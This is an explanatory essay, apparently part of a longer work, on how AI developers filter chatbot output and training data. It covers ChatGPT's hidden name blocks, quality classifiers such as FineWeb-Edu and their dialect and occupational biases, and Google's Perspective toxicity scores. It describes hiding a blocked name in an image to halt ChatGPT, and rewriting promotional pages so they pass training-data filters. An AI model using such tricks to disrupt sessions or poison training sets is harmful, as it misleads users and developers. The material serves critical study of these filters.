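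Complaints about defamation and privacy probably explain some of the list, but no single rule explains all of it. Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in 2023, yet Ars Technica found that his name caused no error. Zittrain and Turley are both cited in The New York Times' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, but the names of other authors cited there caused no error. ZME Science points out that many people besides Scorza have presumably made privacy requests. In an essay quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2024), the Harvard institute he directs, Zittrain called the error "as cryptic as Microsoft Windows' blue screen of death". He had noticed the block some time earlier and didn't know the reason for it.

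Hood's complaint shows why a company might block a name. ChatGPT had listed him among those found guilty of bribery in a case involving a company linked to Australia's central bank. His lawyers say he had reported the bribes and was never charged, according to Fortune (2023). Retraining a model might not remove one false claim, whereas a filter on the name takes effect immediately. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and ethics at Oxford, told The New York Times that OpenAI might have blocked some prompts because of the legal risk of invented statements.

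But a filter on a name blocks true statements along with false ones. The block on "Brian Hood" would stop ChatGPT from explaining that he was the whistleblower. And since the filter didn't apply to the API, it didn't protect him from false claims in other companies' products built on the same models. It reduced OpenAI's risk in its best-known product but did much less to repair Hood's reputation. Turley told The New York Times that it was "chilling" for academics to be falsely named and then "effectively erased".

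A blocked name can also belong to more than one person. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a student called David Mayer. The New York Times found a David Mayer who had been a theatre professor in Manchester and died in 2023 aged 94. A Chechen rebel on a terrorism watch list had once used the name as an alias, and the professor's family said the mix-up disrupted his travel, froze his payments and blocked his academic mail. OpenAI would not say whether this was related to ChatGPT's block.

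The filter also created a new way to interfere with ChatGPT. Riley Goodside, who worked at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint lettering in a picture of an equation. When ChatGPT read the picture, the session stopped, and a user who hadn't spotted the lettering would not have known why. Ars Technica suggested that a website owner could likewise use a blocked name to stop ChatGPT from reading a page.

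### Whether the lists should be secret

There are good reasons not to publish such lists. Someone who wants abusive output could check a list of blocked slurs for missing spellings. A public list of people who have asked for privacy would draw attention to them. Explaining even one entry can reveal something about the others. When OpenAI called the Mayer block a mistake and removed it but left the other five in place, it implied that those five were deliberate.

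These reasons don't apply equally to every entry. A person asking for help with a hospital database isn't trying to evade a block on the word "gender", and hiding that entry mainly saves the company from having to defend it.

In *Why does Copilot stop answering?* (2024), a forum thread about a different Microsoft product called Copilot, a business customer wrote that Microsoft had refused to share its "responsible AI blueprint". The customer thought the reasons were obvious, but said the system was blocking useful work searches.

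Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. Someone who spots a wrong entry in the Toulouse list can email Prigent, but when a list is hidden, users first have to work out that a filter exists. OpenAI fixed the Mayer block about a week after a Reddit post drew attention to it, but a programmer whose Copilot suggestions stop at "gender" may assume that the tool handles databases poorly, rather than suspect a filter.

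A company could keep its full list private and still tell users when a filter has acted. ChatGPT could have displayed a notice that it was withholding a name for privacy reasons, and Copilot could mark where it has dropped a suggestion. Someone could use such notices to work out the list one entry at a time, but users found six of ChatGPT's blocked names without them.

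## Classifiers that pick high-quality text for training

Developers who use a quality classifier choose what to keep instead of what to remove, and they usually discard far more than a blocklist would. The Toulouse list matched under 1% of the pages the RefinedWeb team checked, whereas FineWeb-Edu, a training set made with a quality classifier, contains only about 9% of its source text.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) describe the usual method in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*. Developers take positive examples from a small trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and an equal number of negative examples at random from the raw web. A program turns each document into a list of numbers that reflects its words and subject, and the classifier learns from these to tell the two groups apart. The classifier then scores web pages, and the developers keep a chosen share, such as the top 10%.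 Some of the random pages used as negative examples are excellent, so the method assumes only that the trusted source is better on average.

An ideal classifier of this kind would give page x the score

s(x) = p_trusted(x) / (p_trusted(x) + p_web(x))

where the two probabilities are those of finding such a page in the trusted source and in the raw web. A page that is four times as likely in the trusted source scores 0.8. A page that is common in both scores only 0.5, so to score well a page must also be unlike most of the web. Everyday conversation fills novels but also web forums, so it would tend to get a middling score even if the trusted source were full of novels.

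### GPT-3 and the pages Reddit liked

OpenAI used a quality classifier for GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, took their positive examples from Wikipedia, books from the web and a collection called WebText. OpenAI had made WebText for an earlier model from pages linked in Reddit posts with at least 3 karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). The negative examples came from unfiltered Common Crawl.

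Brown and colleagues did not use a fixed cut-off. For each page they drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which produces many small numbers and a few large ones, and kept the page if the number was greater than 1 minus its score. With their setting, α = 9, the chance of keeping a page works out as

P(kept) = 1 / (2 − score)^9

A page scoring 0.9 had a 42% chance of staying, one scoring 0.5 had a 2.6% chance, and one scoring 0 had a 0.2% chance, so a little text unlike the trusted sources got through.

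*The Pile* (2021), an open collection, copied the method but used α = 3, which kept 24% of its web pages and gave the amount of text needed; α = 9 would have kept 6%. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) used a similar filter to make training sets at six levels of strictness, and found that models trained on the most heavily filtered text did worse on later tests. A shortage of text can't explain this, because the sets were all the same size.

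The Reddit users whose votes shaped WebText were upvoting links they found funny, shocking or useful, not choosing text for a language model. Reddit users were also disproportionately young and male. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) cites a 2016 survey in which 71% of them were male and 59% were aged 18 to 29. In a public copy of WebText, 1% of websites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and the Guardian supplied the most.

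### School newspapers

OpenAI did not release its classifier, so Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. Their version told trusted text from raw web text 92% of the time. They ran it on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 US high schools that used the same website template. This let them compare similar kinds of writing from very different places.

For 968 of the schools, they compared the average score with census and education data. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in cities and in places with more expensive homes or more adults with degrees. Each effect was small when the others were held constant. A doubling of home values, or a rise of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees, was associated with an increase of one percentage point in the average score.

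The effects add up, though. The model predicts a score about 11 points higher for a school in a fully urban county, where 60% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $800,000, than for a school of the same size in a fully rural county, where the figures are 20% and $200,000. GPT-3's rule is nearly twice as likely to keep an article scoring 0.41 as one scoring 0.30 (1.5% against 0.8%), so a modest difference in scores can greatly change what ends up in the training data.

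But together these factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, and public schools scored slightly higher than private ones. Subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by 5 points, and doubling an article's length raised it by 9. The comparison of schools did not account for subject, so part of the rural gap may come from what students write about rather than from a penalty for rural English.

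Gururangan and colleagues also tried the filter on writing that other people had already judged:

- News articles from outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about the same as articles from reliable outlets.
- The scores of 12,100 essays from an English test for foreign students had little to do with the examiners' marks. The question mattered far more: essays about advertising scored much higher than essays about travelling in a group, which drew on personal experience.
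- Poetry and plays that had won a Pulitzer Prize tended to score lower than fan fiction.

The filter measures how closely a text resembles news, encyclopaedias and books, so a false news story can score highly. Developers use filters in large part to remove junk, such as stray code and repeated privacy policies, but Gururangan and colleagues did not test how well this one does that. A filter could remove junk well and still be poor at picking the better of two competent articles.

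### Whose websites stay

*AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page. The study paired each description with another page from the same site and ran ten filters on that second page: six for quality and four that detect whether a page is in English. For most filters, it calculated whose pages would remain if a developer kept only the top-scoring 10%, and whose would be removed if a developer dropped the bottom 10%. If a filter treated all occupations alike, every figure in this table would be 10%.

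| Trusted source | Kept most often in the top 10% | Removed often in the bottom 10% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's mixture | Correspondents (38%), game developers (37%) | Home inspectors (33%), realtors (24%) |
| Pages linked on Reddit | Game developers (43%), game designers (39%) | Home inspectors (31%), realtors (26%) |
| Pages cited by Wikipedia | Correspondents (32%), mayors (30%) | Quilters (25%), home inspectors (24%) |
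| Wikipedia | Laureates (35%), sopranos (33%) | Wedding planners (21%), people who call themselves "momma" (20%) |

A developer who changes the trusted source also changes whose writing the classifier rates highly. Home inspectors' pages score poorly with almost every classifier, perhaps because much of what they put online is advertising. But someone asking a chatbot about a damp cellar might want it to have been trained on a few of those pages.

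Lucy and colleagues expected organisations to score higher than individuals because they can afford editors, but nearly all the filters favoured individuals. Organisations' pages were shorter and more repetitive. People in prestigious occupations had slightly higher quality scores, but the team found no significant link between a country's scores and its wealth.

Pages from Asia were more likely to be removed, mainly by the language detectors. One detector was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some detectors mistook the names of people, places and products for another language, and many of the pages really were in two languages. The website of a Taipei restaurant with a menu in Chinese and English could be removed for that reason. Lucy and colleagues add that removal isn't always a loss to the owner, who may not want a company to train on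 the site.

### FineWeb-Edu's grades

To label pages for FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 grade 460,000 pages from FineWeb for educational value, from 0 to 5, adding points one at a time. A page earns the third point if it is suitable for teaching and introduces ideas from the school curriculum. To earn the fifth, it must be ideal for young pupils and free of complex content, so a clear page about quantum field theory can't score 5. The team deliberately set the criteria at school level because it did not want Llama 3 to favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts.

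Grading all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb with a model as large as Llama 3 would have cost too much, so Penedo and colleagues trained a small classifier on 410,000 of Llama 3's grades and tested it on the other 50,000. At a cut-off of 3, it scored 82% on F1, a measure that falls when a classifier passes pages it should reject or rejects pages it should pass. The test treated Llama 3's grades as the correct answers. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 hours of computing on a high-end chip. The team kept pages with a grade of at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens.

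The classifier copies Llama 3's preferences about style as well as its judgements of quality. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had another language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to keep the information the same. The average grade rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and about 6% of the pages went from failing to passing. Some of the increase may be deserved, since the grading instructions reward clear and orderly writing. Still, someone could rewrite promotional material in the same way to get it into a training set.

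Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz also asked students to grade 100 pages using the instructions given to Llama, with three students grading each page. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, a large gap on a scale of 0 to 5 with a cut-off at 3. The gap may be smaller on ordinary pages, because the sample was drawn from pages whose scores had changed most after rewriting.

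### African American English

Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, applied the dialect detector from Dodge and colleagues' audit of C4 to 12 training sets, sampling the largest. The detector labelled 0.18% of documents as African American English in RedPajama-v2, a lightly filtered collection, and 0.007% in the original RedPajama. The educational filter used to make FineWeb-Edu from FineWeb reduced the share roughly thirtyfold, from about 0.03% to 0.0009%, or about 16,000 of 1.8 billion documents. Deas and colleagues treat FineWeb-Edu as a baseline because it was designed to contain educational text rather than everyday language.

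They then tested 16 filters on texts from RedPajama-v2, half labelled African American English and half White Mainstream English. The filters included a language detector, a toxicity classifier and many quality filters, including FineWeb-Edu's. Thirteen of the 16, including the language and toxicity filters, were more likely to remove the African American English. Two of the three exceptions were classifiers trained to recognise Wikipedia.

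All of these findings depend on the detector's accuracy. Unlike the earlier audit, Deas and colleagues had three native speakers of African American English, all trained in linguistics or computational linguistics, judge 1,054 texts that the detector had picked from C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the detector gave a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those with a probability of 0.9 or more, the range where the detector was most often wrong.

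Many of the false hits were lists of search terms or the names of artists such as Lil Wayne. Others were in different varieties of English, such as Hawaiian Creole. The detector learned from tweets, where mentioning a rapper may well be a clue to how a person writes, but it isn't one on a web page stuffed with keywords to attract search engines.

The dialect's real share of these training sets is therefore uncertain. If the check is representative, fewer than half of the pages counted in C4's figure of 0.07% are in African American English. But most of those pages had a probability below 0.5, a range the check did not cover, and nobody has counted the African American English pages that the detector missed.

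The C4 audit's figure of 42% has the same weakness, because it is the share of labelled pages that the word list deleted, and many of the labels were wrong. The direction of the result still seems right, because the native speakers found the dialect more often among the deleted pages than among the kept ones. In their sample, the list therefore deleted a larger share of the genuine dialect pages than of the mislabelled ones.

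The test of 16 filters provides weaker evidence. Its texts all had a probability of at least 0.8, a range in which the speakers had confirmed at most 31% of the C4 texts. A filter that correctly removes lists of rappers' names would look biased against the dialect in this test. Such lists might also explain the exceptions, because Wikipedia has many articles about musicians, and Lucy and colleagues found that a classifier trained on it favours websites about music. Deas and colleagues ran a second test on recorded conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics, and most filters scored the conversations highest, but that test included no mainstream English for comparison.

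Penedo and colleagues provide better evidence. They measured how well their models predict tweets using perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts a text. On tweets labelled African American English, perplexity was 247 for a model trained on FineWeb and 575 for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. On tweets labelled white-aligned, the figures were 99 and 192. The detector that assigned these labels should be more reliable on tweets than on web pages. Educational filtering made both groups' tweets harder to predict and raised the ratio between their perplexities from 2.5 to 3.

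Keeping more of the labelled text would not necessarily help. The native speakers thought 51% of the C4 texts in which they found the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were companies' social media posts, such as one telling readers to "ball out" by clicking a link. The speakers also judged 29% of the texts inappropriate for a chatbot to produce and 25% stereotyped, but they hardly agreed on which ones (kappas of 0.19 and −0.02), so those two figures are unreliable. A developer who wanted a model to understand African American English would do better to look for good sources, such as recorded conversations, than to loosen a filter.

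### What the benchmarks reward

Developers accept these losses because quality classifiers improve test results. Penedo and colleagues trained two models of the same size on the same number of tokens, one from FineWeb and one from FineWeb-Edu. The FineWeb-Edu model scored 37% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from academic exams, compared with 33% for the FineWeb model. On ARC, which consists of school science questions, it scored 57%, compared with 46%. Using FineWeb-Edu can also greatly reduce the cost of training. The model trained on it reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while one trained on Matrix, the next best open training set on that test, needed about 300 billion.

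Penedo and colleagues asked Llama 3 to find pages that would help teach the school curriculum, and then tested their model with exam questions. The improvement is real and would help a pupil with science homework, but exam scores don't measure what the model lost elsewhere. The team's perplexity figures give some idea of that. The FineWeb-Edu model was better at predicting Wikipedia articles about mathematics (9.9 against 12.7), but worse at predicting those about arts and entertainment (19.0 against 13.7) and Reddit posts. The team acknowledges that it used only academic benchmarks and that tests closer to how people use chatbots might be more reliable.

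Benchmarks also influence the choice of trusted source. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared filters by the test scores of the resulting models. The best filter's positive examples were instructions with answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. A mixture of positive examples like GPT-3's led to lower scores. According to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, the team chose the best examples by testing which candidates raised the scores. In practice, this made test performance the standard for "quality".

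The Apple team openly ranked web pages by their similarity to benchmark questions, leaving out the questions used for the final test, and kept the top 10%. Its models matched those trained on text chosen by the *DataComp-LM* filter with less than half the computation, and those trained on unfiltered text with about a fifth. The team reports that models trained on text selected to match the standard benchmarks lost some broader ability. When it selected text to match 39 other benchmarks instead, the models still did well on the standard ones, so using a wider range of benchmarks seems to reduce the problem.

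Nait Saada and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. As they made their filters stricter, their models usually got better at school science questions. But with most of the trusted sources they tried, strict filtering made the models worse at predicting the trusted text, in some cases worse than a model trained on the unfiltered web. The pages that passed the filter resembled the benchmarks more than the trusted text they were supposed to match.

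Deas and colleagues point out that common benchmarks draw on academic exams and video captions, which are unlikely to include African American English. A developer whose filter removes all of it from the training data will therefore see no change in the score. The benchmarks also leave out most of what home inspectors know, so losing that wouldn't change the score either. These losses can be large, since Stranisci and Hardmeier found that quality filters remove far more mentions of named people than word lists do.

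The trade-off may ease as models grow. The Apple team estimates that keeping only the top 3% of pages works best when training a small model, but keeping the top 30% works best with a thousand times as much computation. A developer with a large budget could then keep more kinds of writing and also get better test scores.

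## Google's Perspective API and its definition of toxicity

Perspective API is the best-known classifier for abuse, and Google has offered it for free since 2017. A website sends it a comment and gets back a "toxicity" score between 0 and 1. Google trained it on comments that paid readers had rated for unpleasantness. It was designed for people who run comment sections, but researchers later used it to clean training text and grade language models.

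### From Wikipedia's arguments to the news

Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on threats such as online harassment and censorship, built Perspective with Google's Counter Abuse Technology team. In *The fabrics of machine moderation*, Rieder and Skop (2021) trace the project to a meeting where women targeted by Gamergate, a video game harassment campaign, told Jigsaw staff about relentless attempts to silence them. Jigsaw concluded that moderation could help people speak, and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of comments.

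The first training data came from early work with the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. Wikipedia's editors discuss articles on "talk pages", sometimes rudely. According to Jigsaw's *Research* page, about 5,000 crowd-workers rated roughly 160,000 comments from these pages.

The New York Times then shared 16 million reader comments going back to 2007, along with its moderators' decisions. Jigsaw used them to train a separate set of models, one of which estimates how likely a Times moderator is to reject a comment. Other news outlets used that model too, which spread the Times's standards for comments to other sites. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the Times, told Rieder and Skop that the moderators' tags were "not perfect". Most rejected comments had been tagged only as "inflammatory".

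The Times's moderators use the scores to sort comments into batches, while the Spanish newspaper El País uses them to warn people before they post. By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw (2021).

### Two definitions of toxicity

Jigsaw publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and is also "likely to make people leave a discussion".

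The crowd-workers who labelled the training data had a looser instruction, which Rieder and Skop quote from Jigsaw's public files. It covered comments that were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion". Hartmann and colleagues point out that this lets an annotator label a comment toxic for meeting either condition. The instruction also replaces "likely" with "somewhat likely".

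Football fans who call each other donkeys after a bad match are being rude, but they may not intend to leave the discussion. Their comments are toxic under the instruction but not under the public definition. A polite but gruesome account of an eye operation could also count as toxic under the instruction alone, because it might drive people away without being rude to anyone. A classifier learns from its labels, so Perspective follows the instruction, which is looser than the definition on its website.

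Most insults probably satisfy both definitions. The difference matters most for friendly swearing and banter, which can be rude without being hostile. Nobody seems to have counted how many labels would change under the stricter definition.

### Does toxicity make people leave?

The public definition also assumes that toxicity drives people away, but an experiment on social media found nearly the opposite. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. The extension recorded what everyone saw for two weeks. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group without telling them.

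The extension used Detoxify, an open classifier trained on data that Jigsaw published, with almost the same definition of toxicity as Perspective. It hid text scoring above 0.3, about 7% of what the group would have seen. Hiding this text reduced their time on Facebook by 9.2%, or 1.3 minutes a day, and increased their time on a set of other websites, mostly social media such as Reddit, by 1.8 minutes a day.

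In a follow-up survey with 4,120 participants, people who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think toxicity arouses curiosity, and they warn that people may spend more time on something that makes them worse off.

This doesn't refute Jigsaw's original concern that people give up on speaking. Jigsaw cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. The experiment measured average use, which can stay high when a quarrel draws many onlookers, even if the person under attack closes their account. Hiding toxic posts also made the participants' own posts and comments less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter.

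Whether a comment is "likely to make people leave" depends on who is reading it, but Perspective treats this as a property of the text and gives one score for all readers. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, Kumar, Kelley and colleagues surveyed 17,280 people and found that LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a random comment toxic.

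### What the score means

Perspective scores a short piece of text by itself, with no information from the website about who wrote it, whom it addresses or what came before. "You absolute bastard" gets the same score whether a stranger is threatening someone or a friend is reacting to news of a lottery win. The crowd-workers didn't see the surrounding conversation either.

Jigsaw's research page lists work on this problem in which seeing the previous comment changed people's judgement of a significant number of comments, making some seem worse and others better. Giving classifiers the same context, however, did not make them more accurate.

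Hartmann and colleagues cite research showing that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. That is around 85 words of English, enough for most comments but not for most web pages, so a developer who submitted whole pages would usually get scores based only on the opening lines.

Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would see the comment as toxic. The score does not measure severity, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that only half of readers notice.

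The score is not a reliable probability for real comments either. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw adjusted the scores using a collection in which half the comments were toxic. The share in real discussions is usually much lower. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019), a Jigsaw paper, describes a set of 1.8 million comments from online forums, of which 8% were toxic.

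Suppose a score of 0.8 really did mean an 80% chance of toxicity in the half-toxic collection. Those are odds of 4 to 1. To find the odds in a forum where 8% of comments are toxic, multiply by the ratio of toxic to harmless comments there:

4 × (0.08 / 0.92) ≈ 0.35

Odds of 0.35 to 1 are a chance of about 26%. If only 1% of the forum's comments were toxic, the chance would be 4%. A moderator who removed every comment scoring above 0.8, expecting four in five removals to be correct, could be badly wrong.

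Jigsaw suggested thresholds, but for particular tasks. Researchers often chose their own, such as 0.7, and many did not report them.

### "I am a gay man"

Jigsaw's own staff described Perspective's best-known failure, which was giving harmless sentences about groups such as gay people and Muslims toxicity scores that were too high. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) reported that early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Slides from a Jigsaw talk, published by Data Council, list scores of 0.82 for "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" and 0.46 for "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam". A website that blocked comments scoring above 0.7 would have blocked the festival announcement.

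The cause was in the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments were toxic, so Bayes' rule gives the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic:

P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") = 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 58%

*Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity* (2020) supports this with a direct count. Annotators had labelled 57.4% of the 868 comments containing "gay" as toxic, so a classifier that labelled all of them toxic would have been right more often than wrong. So few harmless examples gave a classifier little basis for distinguishing people who used the word as an insult from people who used it to describe themselves.

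Dixon and colleagues fixed this by adding harmless examples. They took 4,620 pieces of text containing the affected words from Wikipedia articles, which they assumed would rarely be toxic. They checked 1,000 of them and found that 99.5% were harmless. Toxic comments tend to be short, so they added enough examples at each length that a comment containing "gay" was no more likely to be toxic than any other comment of similar length.

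They then compared the new classifier with the original and with a control, which had received 4,620 random pieces of Wikipedia text instead. The test consisted of 77,000 artificial sentences made by inserting identity terms into templates such as "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "I hate all ___". To see how unevenly each classifier treated the terms, they added up the gaps between its overall false positive rate (FPR) and its rate for each term t:

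Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

The fix reduced this total by 29%, so most of the unevenness remained. The random text slightly increased the total, which shows that the improvement came from the choice of examples. Accuracy on ordinary comments hardly changed.

Borkan and colleagues later tested the fix in the live service by comparing Perspective's first toxicity model with its sixth, released in August 2018. One of their measures is the probability that the model scores a random toxic sentence without a given identity term higher than a random harmless sentence with that term. It is 1 for a perfect model and 0.5 for random guessing.

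| Term in the harmless sentence | First model | Sixth model |
|---|---|---|
| homosexual | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| gay | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| lesbian | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| transgender | 0.93 | 0.99 |

On simple made-up sentences, the first model did worse than chance for "homosexual", and the sixth did much better. On real comments, the improvement was clear for those under 100 characters, where the bias had been worst and Jigsaw had added most of the new examples. Across comments of all lengths, much less changed. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people did not improve even among the short ones, because Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups.

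Some of the imbalance reflects real abuse. In Borkan and colleagues' set of comments, 28% of those that mentioned gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% overall. Collecting more comments from the same forums would not remove the pattern, because people there attack gay people more than most other groups. Jigsaw's fix weakens the link between the word and the label, but only for words on a hand-picked list of 51 terms covering ethnicity, sexual orientation, age and disability. Rieder and Skop note that the list had no terms for social class.

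### Grading language models

Language model researchers used Perspective to judge far more text than people could read. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman et al., 2020) contains about 100,000 sentence openings from the web. A language model continues each opening, and Perspective scores the continuation. Stanford's HELM, a large collection of tests for language models, also used Perspective to measure toxicity.

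These tests helped make Perspective a standard, because anyone comparing a new model with older ones had to use the same tool. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) still used Perspective to score responses to prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*, comparing GPT-2, a model from 2019, with a version steered away from toxic language. The paper acknowledges that Perspective may flag African American English as toxic and can miss implied abuse.

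Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 83 tested Perspective against other classifiers or human labels, and 50 used it to study online discussion, often to measure something other than toxicity. Political incivility need not involve swearing or hatred, and one team found that Perspective's scores poorly matched human judgements of it in tweets by members of the US Congress. The F1 score was at most 0.33 at any threshold they chose.

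### Filtering what they learn from

Developers at Google and DeepMind also used Perspective to remove toxic text before training. Jigsaw advised websites against fully automated moderation, on the grounds that a classifier will always make some mistakes. But filtering a training set is essentially fully automated, since no moderator reviews the deleted pages.

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind tested several ways of making models less toxic, including filtering the training text. Even simple methods greatly improved scores on *RealToxicityPrompts*, but the models became worse at predicting text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects. When people read the output of the most heavily treated models, they often disagreed with Perspective about the continuations it still scored as toxic, many of which were apparently false positives.

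*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found similar damage with a range of detoxification methods. Xu and colleagues gave models prompts that were written in African American English or mentioned minority groups. Detoxification reduced the quality of the continuations more for these prompts than for other text. They blamed misleading patterns in the data used to detect toxicity, like the one Dixon and colleagues had found for "gay". A model that learns from such data to avoid toxic language may also learn to avoid mentioning the groups that toxic comments are about.

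A model can score well on a toxicity test by avoiding a topic. If a user writes "My girlfriend and I are two women planning a wedding" and the model gives a vague, harmless reply, the reply will get a low toxicity score even though it doesn't help the user plan the wedding.

Leaving toxic text in also has drawbacks. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre and colleagues trained 28 language models on differently selected text. Filtering out toxic pages made models less likely to produce toxic language, but also worse at general tasks and at recognising toxicity. A developer who wants a polite chatbot might accept that, but removing most examples of abuse would be a strange choice for a developer building a guard model, which has to recognise it.

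### When one tool does both jobs

The damage is hard to see when a developer uses Perspective both to filter training text and to grade the result. In an invented example, two models each write 1,000 replies, one trained on everything and the other on text that Perspective has filtered.

| | Unfiltered model | Filtered model |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive replies that Perspective flags | 20 | 15 |
| Harmless replies about gay people that Perspective flags | 80 | 5 |
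| Toxicity reported by Perspective | 10% | 2% |

Reported toxicity falls by four fifths, but the abuse that Perspective detects falls by only a quarter. Most of the reported drop occurs because the filtered model no longer talks about gay people. The table omits any abuse that Perspective misses, but that abuse passed the filter into the training text and may appear in either model's replies.

Hartmann and colleagues call this circular evaluation. They also describe a wider version, in which researchers trained other classifiers on Perspective's scores and then judged those classifiers by how well they agreed with Perspective. A new classifier could score lower for correctly recognising "I am a gay man" as harmless.

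People who read the replies could tell the two kinds of flagged text apart, as DeepMind's raters did. A second classifier would also help if it made different mistakes from Perspective's. Detoxify would be a poor choice because it was trained on Jigsaw's data and so may share many of those mistakes.

It is uncertain how much this circularity has distorted the field. Hartmann and colleagues say their argument rests on a review of published work and that they have not measured the effect. The studies by Welbl and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues show the losses in particular models, most of which are small by current standards.

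### Scores that change with time and language

Toxicity classifiers need retraining because people invent new slurs and coded insults, and Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time. But users could not keep using an older version, and Jigsaw did not announce every update.

Hartmann and colleagues report findings from Pozzobon and colleagues, who in 2023 rescored *RealToxicityPrompts* with a newer version of Perspective. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, although the text had not changed. Rescoring the results of HELM's toxicity test also changed the ranking of its 37 models.

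The newer scores may well have been more accurate. But a researcher who compared a new model's score with a figure published two years earlier might have credited the model with an improvement that came from the change in Perspective. For a fair comparison, the researcher would have had to obtain the older model's output and rescore it.

Scores also differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. With a threshold of 0.7, a filter would remove an English page for the insult and keep the Hindi one. This example covers only one word, and Hindi was not among the languages that Rieder and Skop listed that year as additions to English, so the low score may reflect use of the tool outside its intended range rather than its performance within that range. Perspective later covered 18 languages.

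Another study found the opposite error in German text, which Perspective rates as more toxic than comparable text in other languages. A developer who applied one threshold to a multilingual collection would therefore remove too much German text and leave in too much abuse in Hindi.

### Why there is so much criticism

Critics know a lot about Perspective partly because Jigsaw published training data, descriptions of its models, its instructions for annotators and its own tests for bias. After finding the problem with identity terms, Jigsaw ran a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues say that Perspective's failures are "unusually well documented" as a result, and that the amount of criticism doesn't show it was worse than tools nobody can inspect. They add that Perspective found hate speech better than academic models did in realistic tests, although all of the tools did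 badly.

A company deciding whether to be this open might wrongly conclude that it shouldn't be, because competitors that keep their data and errors private can attract far fewer critical papers.

However, Jigsaw did not document everything about its models. Rieder and Skop could not establish exactly what was in the data behind the main toxicity model, and found a public description of that model's performance only for English. Hartmann and colleagues say Jigsaw did not document who its annotators were. So outsiders who measure a bias against a dialect can't tell whether it came from the annotators, their instructions or the comments they labelled.

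### The end of the service

In 2021, Rieder and Skop asked what would happen if Google decided to stop Perspective. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, and that Jigsaw won't help users move to another service. The announcement says Perspective is closing because AI has advanced, there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind, and Jigsaw wants to work on other problems.

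In *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a thread for users of the forum software Discourse, people recommended general language models with written instructions as an alternative to Perspective. These let a forum owner describe the behaviour to look for, which Perspective never allowed.

Researchers have a harder problem, because scores from a new tool are not comparable with ten years of published results. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, including *RealToxicityPrompts*. They collected the scores between May and August 2026, for toxicity and five related labels such as threat and insult. For privacy and licensing reasons, they publish only the scores and the identifiers needed to match them to the original texts. Some of those texts may no longer be on the web. Jigsaw gives no public version number, so they recorded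 the time of each request.

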